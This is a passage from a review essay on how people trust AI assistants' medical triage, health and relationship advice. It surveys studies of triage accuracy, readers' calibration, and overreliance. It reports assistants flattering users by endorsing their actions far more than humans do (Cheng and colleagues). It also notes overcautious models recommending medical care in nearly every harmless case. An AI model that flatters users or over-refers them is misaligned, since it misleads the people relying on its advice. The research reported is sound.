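Such trials are scarce. The largest, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes and guessed the cause and the level of care needed. They then consulted either a DeepSeek assistant or a search engine and answered again. Because both groups answered twice, the researchers can separate the assistant's effect from the effect of thinking again.

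The registry record gives no results, but it shows a weakness in the design. The researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but in the search group only those who finished in under three. This may have removed a larger share of hasty participants from the DeepSeek group, which would make the assistant look better than it is, although some difference in the limits is understandable because chatting takes longer than searching. The DeepSeek models are also less than a year newer than the ones Bean and colleagues tested, so even a clear result would not establish how well people do with the assistants of late 2026.

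*SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a conversational agent for everyday symptoms, surveys people about symptoms they have actually had instead of using vignettes. It also asks what they did about those symptoms after receiving a diagnosis, so the answers describe real choices, although they rely on people's memory.

### Advice from newer models, tested without users

Many more studies test the models alone, which shows what advice a person would receive after describing everything correctly.

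Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 45 descriptions that people had posted online when they wanted to know whether to seek care. They ran each description ten times per model, and the models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 74%. The most accurate model was o1-mini, from 2024, and newer models were not more accurate overall.

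Most of the errors came from minor complaints that people could have handled at home. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on recommended medical care in every case that needed it, but also in 99% of the cases that didn't. Nobody who follows that advice misses necessary care, but it is almost useless for deciding whether to seek care, because people get the same recommendation almost whatever they type. According to Kopka and colleagues, lay people usually recognise emergencies and have more trouble deciding when they can stay at home, so the assistants are worst at the decision people most need help with. The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial instead chose care that was not urgent enough, so some of them might have benefited from a more cautious assistant.

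Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why models tend not to recommend self-care. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel gave ten ChatGPT models the same 45 cases but changed the instructions. One version asked the models to reason as experienced people do under uncertainty, by recognising a familiar pattern and then imagining how a course of action would turn out. Accuracy on the self-care cases rose from 13.4% to 29.8%, while overall accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.6%. Ordinary users are unlikely to write such instructions, but a developer could build them in.

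Both sets of tests contained only two emergencies, so they provide little evidence about dangerous mistakes. A comparison of newer assistants on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, included 50 high-risk responses per model. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of these responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, which suggests that the choice of assistant can matter as much as its release date.

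### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and within weeks a test of it drew wide attention. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 vignettes written by clinicians to test its triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The main finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough.

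The 60 vignettes came from 30 cases, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with measurements such as blood test results added. The researchers ran every vignette in 16 variations that changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a barrier to getting care or a remark meant to sway the judgement. The product had to answer with one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The researchers instructed it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

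The 52% comes from just two cases. Supplementary tables from Ramaswamy and colleagues show 33 under-triaged responses out of 64, and 28 of the 33 concern a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other five concern diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the product recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

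In mild cases, the product often sent people to a doctor unnecessarily. When staying at home was the right choice and the vignette gave only symptoms and history, it recommended staying at home in 3 of 64 responses. When the vignette also included test results, it did so in about two-thirds. Someone at home with a sore throat usually has no test results, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to ordinary users.

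But extra information did not always help. All five misses on ketoacidosis came from the version with blood tests. In a vignette about suicidal thoughts, the product displayed a crisis message in all 16 runs with symptoms only, and in none of the 16 runs that added measurements. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with the swaying remark and in 3.3% without it. People who have partly made up their minds before they ask may add such remarks without meaning to.

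OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, Pulse Today reports.

### How much of the failure came from the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a version of that objection. They first gave five models an asthma case the researchers had devised, changing only how the models had to answer. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both recommended it in all 25 runs when they could answer in free text. Two Claude models answered correctly in every run in both formats.

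An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' poor performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that general claim after repeating the test with the 60 original vignettes and six models. This time a second doctor checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

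| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter required | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter required | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free-text answers made the emergency results look worse. When the message was in the patient's own words, every under-triaged answer fell into category C. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they usually chose D. The format may change both what a model recommends and how a judge scores it, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

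Doctors also disagreed about whether the asthma patient needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues' panel agreed that the patient did, but the doctor who reviewed a sample of the replies did not think the need was clear. One doctor's opinion on a small sample doesn't overturn the panel's, but because this case accounts for most of the 52%, the figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies. The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models.

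### Knowing the risk and acting on it

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, offer another explanation for the missed emergencies. A model may recognise that a patient could be in danger and still set too high a bar for sending them to hospital. Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, and let R be the cost of missing an emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying away is greater:

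p × R > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + R)

If an unnecessary emergency visit and a missed emergency are equally bad, a patient should seek emergency care when the probability of needing it is above 50%. If a missed emergency is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%, and at ten times, to about 9%. A patient with a 30% chance of needing emergency care should therefore go in the last two cases but not in the first.

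Yamin and colleagues gave models Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes and asked separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. GPT-5-mini, the model reported to underlie ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases by danger very well. When told to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more people to hospital unnecessarily. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies without that instruction, but also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. The threshold for recommending emergency care explains much of ChatGPT Health's failure to catch emergencies, but not all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would allow at the same rate of false alarms.

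These results weaken the idea that current models can't recognise emergencies. They don't show whether people would describe their symptoms well enough, or go to hospital when told to. Every vignette gave the model an orderly account of the case, and none of the tests let a patient answer questions. The lack of patient replies matters because, by a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication made the next step depend on something the patient still had to report or check.

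An assistant's answer can be medically sound and still hard to use. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that advise patients on how urgently to seek care, includes a reply to someone who feels dizzy. The medical information is relevant, but the clarifying question that should decide what happens next comes only at the end, where a dizzy reader may miss it. The advice for suspected ketoacidosis is even harder to follow. Someone told to go to the emergency department if their ketones are high needs a way to test them at home and has to know what counts as high. A doctor may rate that reply as safe even if the person who receives it doesn't seek care.

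## Why fluent and confident answers are trusted

One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial explained their choice of care by saying that the AI seemed confident. People without medical training usually can't check whether a diagnosis is right, but they do notice how long an answer is, whether it is clear, detailed, confident and friendly, and whether its vocabulary suggests expertise.

Fluency and confidence work fairly well as signs of knowledge in people. Someone who knows nothing about diabetes would struggle to write three clear paragraphs on ketoacidosis, and a friend who is often sure but wrong becomes known for it. A language model can write clearly on almost any subject, whether or not its facts are right, so clear writing is little evidence that a particular answer is correct.

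How far a cue should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it comes with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose a friend sounds sure 80% of the time when right and 30% of the time when wrong. A listener who starts at even odds should be about 73% confident in an answer the friend sounds sure of. If an AI assistant sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the same listener should be only about 51% confident in an answer it sounds sure of. Someone who interprets the assistant's tone as they would the friend's is therefore about 22 percentage points too confident.

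False text can also be about as persuasive as true text. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and found that arguing against it was not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that argued for the conspiracy as more informative.

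The researchers allowed the models to lie, so these experiments don't show how often ordinary answers mislead people. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for one, and the models became much worse at promoting a conspiracy theory when the researchers told them to use only accurate information.

### The calibration gap

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers call the probability of the chosen option the model's confidence. In many tests it tracks how often the model is right, but users don't normally see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the model's confidence with how likely people thought the answer was to be correct after reading the model's explanation. The paper calls the difference the calibration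 gap. In its illustration, a model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, someone who reads the explanation gives it 0.95, and the answer is wrong.

For a whole set of answers, the researchers group the answers by confidence and check each group against the share that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It assigns 50% confidence to the other 50, and 25 of those are right. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. Readers who see only the explanations think each answer is 85% likely to be right, but only 70% of the answers are. The readers' calibration error is therefore 15 percentage points, and the calibration gap, which is the difference between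 their error and the model's, is also 15 points.

These readers also can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because they give every answer the same confidence rating. Researchers measure this ability by picking random pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one has the higher rating. Chance is 50%, and the model in the example scores about 74% if ties count as half.

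Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The models' own confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only 59% to 60% for readers' confidence. Readers also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

Some of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected the models to do as well as usual would therefore have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions casts less doubt on the other finding, that readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

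A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People believed answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and believed those with long explanations most. The extra words didn't help them spot mistakes. They ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

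Readers were considerably less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers had better calibrated beliefs and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better answer. A person with a worrying symptom may be better off than these participants, because they may be able to ask a pharmacist or doctor.

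Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Raters tend to prefer long, detailed replies, so training on their preferences would reward them. Models also write one word at a time, and once a model has stated an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports it. The researchers did not test either idea in their experiments.

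### Do people believe wrong medical advice?

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated 44% of GPT-3's answers as low in accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each with an answer, and imagined being the patient, without knowing who had written the answers.

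| Average rating by participants | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow the advice. They found the low-accuracy answers significantly easier to understand, although the two sets were of similar length and scored about the same on a standard readability formula. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer and were right about half the time.

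The "low accuracy" group could include answers that no doctor had called wrong. Each doctor's judgement counted as three points for yes, two for maybe and one for no, and any answer with nine points or fewer out of twelve went into the group, so one yes and three maybes were enough to put it there. The doctors also knew that a machine had written the answers. When six other doctors rated the texts without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and those of the HealthTap doctors. The HealthTap answers weren't especially well written, and one about taping fingers is full of typing errors. The experiment shows that lay people rarely noticed faults that doctors might have disputed, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept plainly harmful advice.

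*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) used cruder mistakes. Its 115 participants, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. The researchers classed ten answers as accurate and five as inaccurate, without having a clinician check them. Depending on the answer, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 11% to 36% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate.

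The answer that fooled the fewest people told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous. The answer that fooled the most people attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. A lay reader can doubt a claim that something is never dangerous, but eye strain is a familiar explanation for a headache, and rejecting that explanation takes some knowledge of what else disturbed vision can mean.

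Denecke and Gabarron report that tone made little difference. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a scale from 1 to 7, and averages calculated from the published scores suggest why tone mattered so little.

| Wording of the answer | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Tentative | 5.3 | 4.1 |

How confident the chatbot seemed to participants depended on whether its advice was accurate and hardly at all on its wording. The tentative wording may have been too subtle, since the headache answer merely began with "probably". Or people may describe a chatbot as confident when they already agree with it. If so, the participant in Bean and colleagues' trial who mentioned the AI's confidence may have believed the answer for some other reason. In either case, the study can't show that tone is unimportant. Its participants also all read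 the answers in the same order, and the researchers did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, an explicit "I am not sure" did change beliefs.

Both studies asked people what they would do. *When Hallucinations Travel* comes a little closer to a decision by having participants choose between medicines, with 295 people in one study and 242 in another. Before choosing, they read standard information and an AI reply that contained more or less serious falsehoods. In the first study, the more serious falsehoods changed how participants understood a risk and how they weighed the medicines' speed against how long their effects lasted. Reading the standard information did not fully protect them.

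### A friendly manner

An assistant that greets people and remembers what they said may seem more trustworthy even if its facts stay the same. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this by varying how conversational a chatbot was and whether people could verify what it told them.

A Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes an experiment in which 477 Americans thought they were testing a new health assistant called Aida. In fact, all saw the same prepared conversation, which included false health claims. In the chatty version, Aida made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

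The chatty version of Aida weakened people's assumption that machines are rigid and unfeeling, and people who held that assumption less strongly trusted Aida more. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that this happened even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Participants did not rate the chatty Aida as more accurate or objective, so its manner seems to have removed a reason for distrust rather than made it look more expert.

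The link between seeing Aida as less mechanical and trusting it more is less certain than the effect of the chatty style. The researchers could randomly assign the style but not how people saw Aida, so people who trusted it for other reasons may have come to see it as less like a machine.

Many people don't correct this kind of trust by checking. Век reports that when participants could choose whether to verify Aida's claims, 61 of 122 did so, and those who checked found the claims much less credible. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that over-reliance persisted when people had access to fact-checking, and that some users checked more than others. In their experiment, too, warmth increased over-reliance only indirectly.

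### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

If people followed advice because its explanation convinced them, they should be more likely to follow advice with a good explanation than advice with none. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this on everyday dilemmas. In one, a man agrees to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

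In the main test, 663 people in the UK judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and judged the dilemma again after reading its advice to take the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for this advice, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

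On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and say it should be interpreted with caution. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it seems good enough, and stop when something in it looks obviously wrong.

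The text without reasons was about as long and polished as the text with them, so it may have looked like an explanation to someone reading quickly. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* similarly asks whether a justification persuades by its content or merely by being there, citing a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer on people asking to skip a photocopier queue.

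Other experiments suggest that people accept advice without even the appearance of an explanation. *Justification optional*, with 1,269 participants, found that people were no more likely to accept moral advice when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was an AI or a human. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people judged whether health claims were true. More than half moved towards the AI's answer when it only labelled the claim true or false.

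A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that longer explanations increase belief. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants whether an answer to a factual question was correct, and most knew little about the subject. But nearly everyone has views on promises to an uncle, so another sentence about integrity or the value of $100 may add nothing they hadn't already considered.

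Fluent writing may matter mostly because it gives readers nothing to object to. People noticed when advice mentioned squirrels or made sweeping claims about heartburn. An ordinary mistake by a good assistant has no such warning sign, so evidence that people reject absurd advice doesn't show that they would reject a plausible but wrong dose.

### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

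People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had been more accurate than a human forecaster. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation. People in their studies gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person.

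Part of the disagreement comes from what people can judge. A forecast is just a number, so people have almost nothing to go by except the algorithm's past record, whereas written advice can seem sensible on its own. In an experiment with 490 people, Landes and colleagues had AdviceAI start by giving half the participants ridiculous advice, such as dealing with idle teammates through daily interpretive dance. Those participants rated its advice 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than the others did. When AdviceAI then gave sensible-looking advice on a dilemma, its earlier failures did not significantly affect how far participants shifted their views. Real users see more than a few answers and may learn something different over months of use.

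How far people follow AI advice also depends on whom they compare the AI with. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly compared it with other lay people. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a 2021 study that compared it with experts. Participants imagined having a tumour that might spread, or owning shares in oil and gas companies that might fall behind. They moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's. The difference was larger for the tumour, but only because people trusted the medical expert more than the financial one; they moved about equally far towards the AI in both cases.

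People's opinions of AI in general can also differ from how they respond to a particular answer. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with more than 2,600 people, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, 189 people showed the same preference in their ratings. But the advice shifted their judgements by the same amount whether it was labelled as ChatGPT's or a philosopher's.

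Reading good answers can weaken people's aversion to AI advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI for 27% of dilemmas at first and for 47% once they had seen the quality of its advice. The share rose to 53.7% when the researchers hid the source, so some aversion to the AI label remained. PsyPost reports that people trusted a specialised health AI no more than they trusted ChatGPT, so a more impressive label may not increase trust.

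*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) provides the clearest sign of caution outside an experiment. Of the 63 people surveyed who had used chatbots for health information, 30 said they had followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. With so few users, the true share could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower, and people may ask chatbots different questions than they bring to other sources. Only 12 had checked the information elsewhere, also a lower share than for the other sources. If people were simply suspicious of chatbots, they would presumably have checked more.

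Avoiding an AI's advice can also do harm. PsyPost reports that people cared more about how intuitive medical advice was than about whether it came from a nurse or an AI. If people judge advice by whether it fits their expectations, they will accept wrong advice that seems familiar and reject correct advice that surprises them.

### When trust is reasonable

An experiment that shows people only false claims can't establish whether they trust an assistant too much. Someone who has used an assistant for a year and found it nearly always right has good reason to believe its next answer, and will be fooled if a researcher has planted an error in it. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and its user knows this but can't tell which answers are wrong. The user has judged the assistant's reliability correctly, but will still tend to believe the ten wrong answers in every hundred. They trust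 it too much only if they think it is right much more often than it is, or if they ignore a warning sign they could have noticed.

Current assistants are right far more often than GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 was, so a level of trust that was excessive in experiments with those models may be justified now. But because mistakes are rarer, users also get less practice at spotting them.

Trust also depends on what else a person can turn to. The formula for blind yielding implies that following an assistant helps whenever it is more accurate than the person would be otherwise, even if it is much less accurate than a doctor. Someone who can't afford a visit may therefore be right to follow the assistant, even if they mistakenly think it is as reliable as a doctor. But most people could use a search engine instead of guessing unaided, and in Bean and colleagues' trial, people with an assistant did no better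 than people who mostly searched.

Many people use assistants to prepare for a doctor's visit, which makes moderate trust less risky. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about symptoms. The interviewees said they used it to get a first idea of how serious a problem was and to prepare questions for a doctor. In a survey of 546 other people, those who rated the AI's explanations highly also tended to say it helped them judge their symptoms sensibly. Ding and Wang call this "calibrated illness appraisal", but they relied on respondents' own ratings and did not check whether their judgements were right. Everyone in the survey had also seen a health professional in the past six months, so it provides little evidence about people who have only an assistant.

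Even when people trust an assistant only as much as its accuracy warrants, they also need to weigh the consequences of a mistake. If an assistant's advice to stay at home with a headache is correct 95% of the time, a person is right to believe it. But a missed emergency is so much worse than an unnecessary hospital visit that the remaining 5% may still be reason enough to go.

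## Relationship advice and assistants that agree with the user

When an assistant tells someone after a quarrel that their partner treated them badly, usually nobody can show that it was wrong, whereas a doctor can show that it was wrong to tell someone with bleeding around the brain to lie down. The assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel, and people who had heard both might still disagree about who was at fault. Users also tend to like support, and training on raters' preferences can reward assistants for giving it.

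Suppose a man writes to an AI assistant that his girlfriend snapped at him over dinner with friends and then didn't speak all the way home. He doesn't mention that he had just told the friends how she lost her job, because he thought it was a funny story. The assistant might reply that her silence was unfair and that she owes him an apology. Or it might sympathise, then ask what they were talking about before she snapped and how she would describe the evening. Both replies fit what he wrote, but after the first he may send her an angry message, while the second gives him a chance to remember the story about the job. He may still not see why it mattered.

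Her silence could also have been anger, shame or tiredness. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) warns that models may turn an ambiguous situation like this into a coherent story too early. Once the assistant has called the silence a punishment, he is likely to ask how to respond to being punished, and the other explanations drop out of the conversation.

The way people ask can also invite agreement. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points out that questions such as "Am I the problem?" can feel shameful to ask. People who ask it often hope the answer is no.

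### What people ask the assistant to do

In *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) collected 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for advice about sex, dating and relationships, and interviewed 17 people about how they use it. Users imagined the AI in several roles. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial of five days of relationship advice, names Interpreter, Therapist and Executive as three of these roles.

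The assistant's role affects how easily the other person's view is overlooked. Someone who wants help interpreting a partner's text message is at least asking about the partner, while someone who wants a message drafted has usually decided what to say, and the assistant can write it well without asking whether sending it is wise. According to Stanford University (2026), the computer scientist Myra Cheng began studying the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to write breakup texts.

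Some people ask chatbots for more than help with wording. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, describes a man who turned to a chatbot called Rick after discovering that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him. The chatbot suggested, among other things, that leaving might help him heal.

Some users are aware of this. Tseng and Liang's participants had their own theories about the AI's limits and used prompting tactics to get around them.

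### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which came with human answers from Reddit users or professional columnists.
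- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every one, the top-voted comment said that they were.
- 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Reddit post from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

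For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the replies, then calculated:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly don't)

On the advice requests, the human rate was 39% and the models' average was 48% higher, in the article's words. This seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because a chart in the article labels each model's bar with its difference from the human rate. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful statements. The average of 48, 51 and 47 matches the article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did.

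These rates count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action, which the median model did for just 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. A rate of 87% therefore amounts to explicit approval in roughly a quarter of all replies. The replies left out were neutral or approved only by implication. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models still endorsed users far more than humans did when the researchers counted those replies in other ways.

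The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to answer each Reddit post with one of two verdicts, and the forum had blamed every poster, so random verdicts would have sided with the poster half the time. The figure shows that models often disagreed with the forum, but to show that they lean towards the user, researchers would also need to know how often the models blame people whom the forum cleared. The advice requests don't have this problem, because the human answers to them could go either way.

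Another objection, raised by Maier and colleagues, is that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect argument, so the models may have looked agreeable only because those people were unusually blunt. Cheng and colleagues checked the conflict posts against judgements from paid online workers, and their conclusion held. Maier and colleagues' own donation experiment is stronger evidence against the objection. Its human advisers chatted live under instructions similar to the AI's, and the AI still affirmed users' plans far more often. The experiment also used ChatGPT-5.5, a much newer model than the ones Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025.

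That answers the objection for strangers giving advice about a donation. Friends who hear about a quarrel may take the user's side much more readily, and neither study compared the AI with friends.

Even a biased adviser can be informative. Suppose an assistant sides with 95% of users who were in the right and 51% of users who were in the wrong. A user who starts at even odds should be about 65% sure of being in the right if the assistant agrees, and only about 9% sure if it disagrees. This assistant's criticism therefore deserves much more attention than its approval.

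### What agreement does to people's view of a conflict

In an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got contradictory answers. People who read one of these answers before judging such a dilemma tended to move towards the side it took, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. But almost nobody faces that dilemma, and the advice did not depend on what the reader already thought.

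Cheng and colleagues studied more ordinary conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about conflicts involving relatives, household duties and similar matters. Forum users had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version in the same style that told them they were wrong.

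Participants then wrote a message to the other person and rated how far they themselves had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, and the researchers combined these answers into one score for willingness to repair the conflict.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out about half, most of whom could not recall anything very similar to one of four example situations. The remaining participants chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had given it hidden instructions to treat the participants' actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

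The table gives the estimated difference between the supportive and disapproving versions, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, named source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
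| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the supportive version higher on every measure of the advice, but it left them less willing to make up. A developer who judged relationship advice by ratings or repeat visits would therefore choose the supportive version.

The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, about half as large for feeling in the right and just over a third as large for willingness to repair the relationship. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so an adviser may be less able to change their minds. The published percentages also imply that willingness to repair averaged about 4.4 among people who talked to the supportive version and 4.9 among those who talked to the disapproving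 one. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so on average both groups still leaned slightly towards making up.

Neither a warm, informal tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. People did trust the reply more and rate it more highly when they believed a human had written it. The supportive reply had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. In the live chats, participants described the two versions as objective about equally often, even though the supportive version mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies.

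### How much of the effect comes from agreement?

Nobody in these experiments talked to a neutral assistant or went without advice, so the results don't show which version changed people's views. The supportive version may have made people feel more in the right, the disapproving version may have made them feel less so, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

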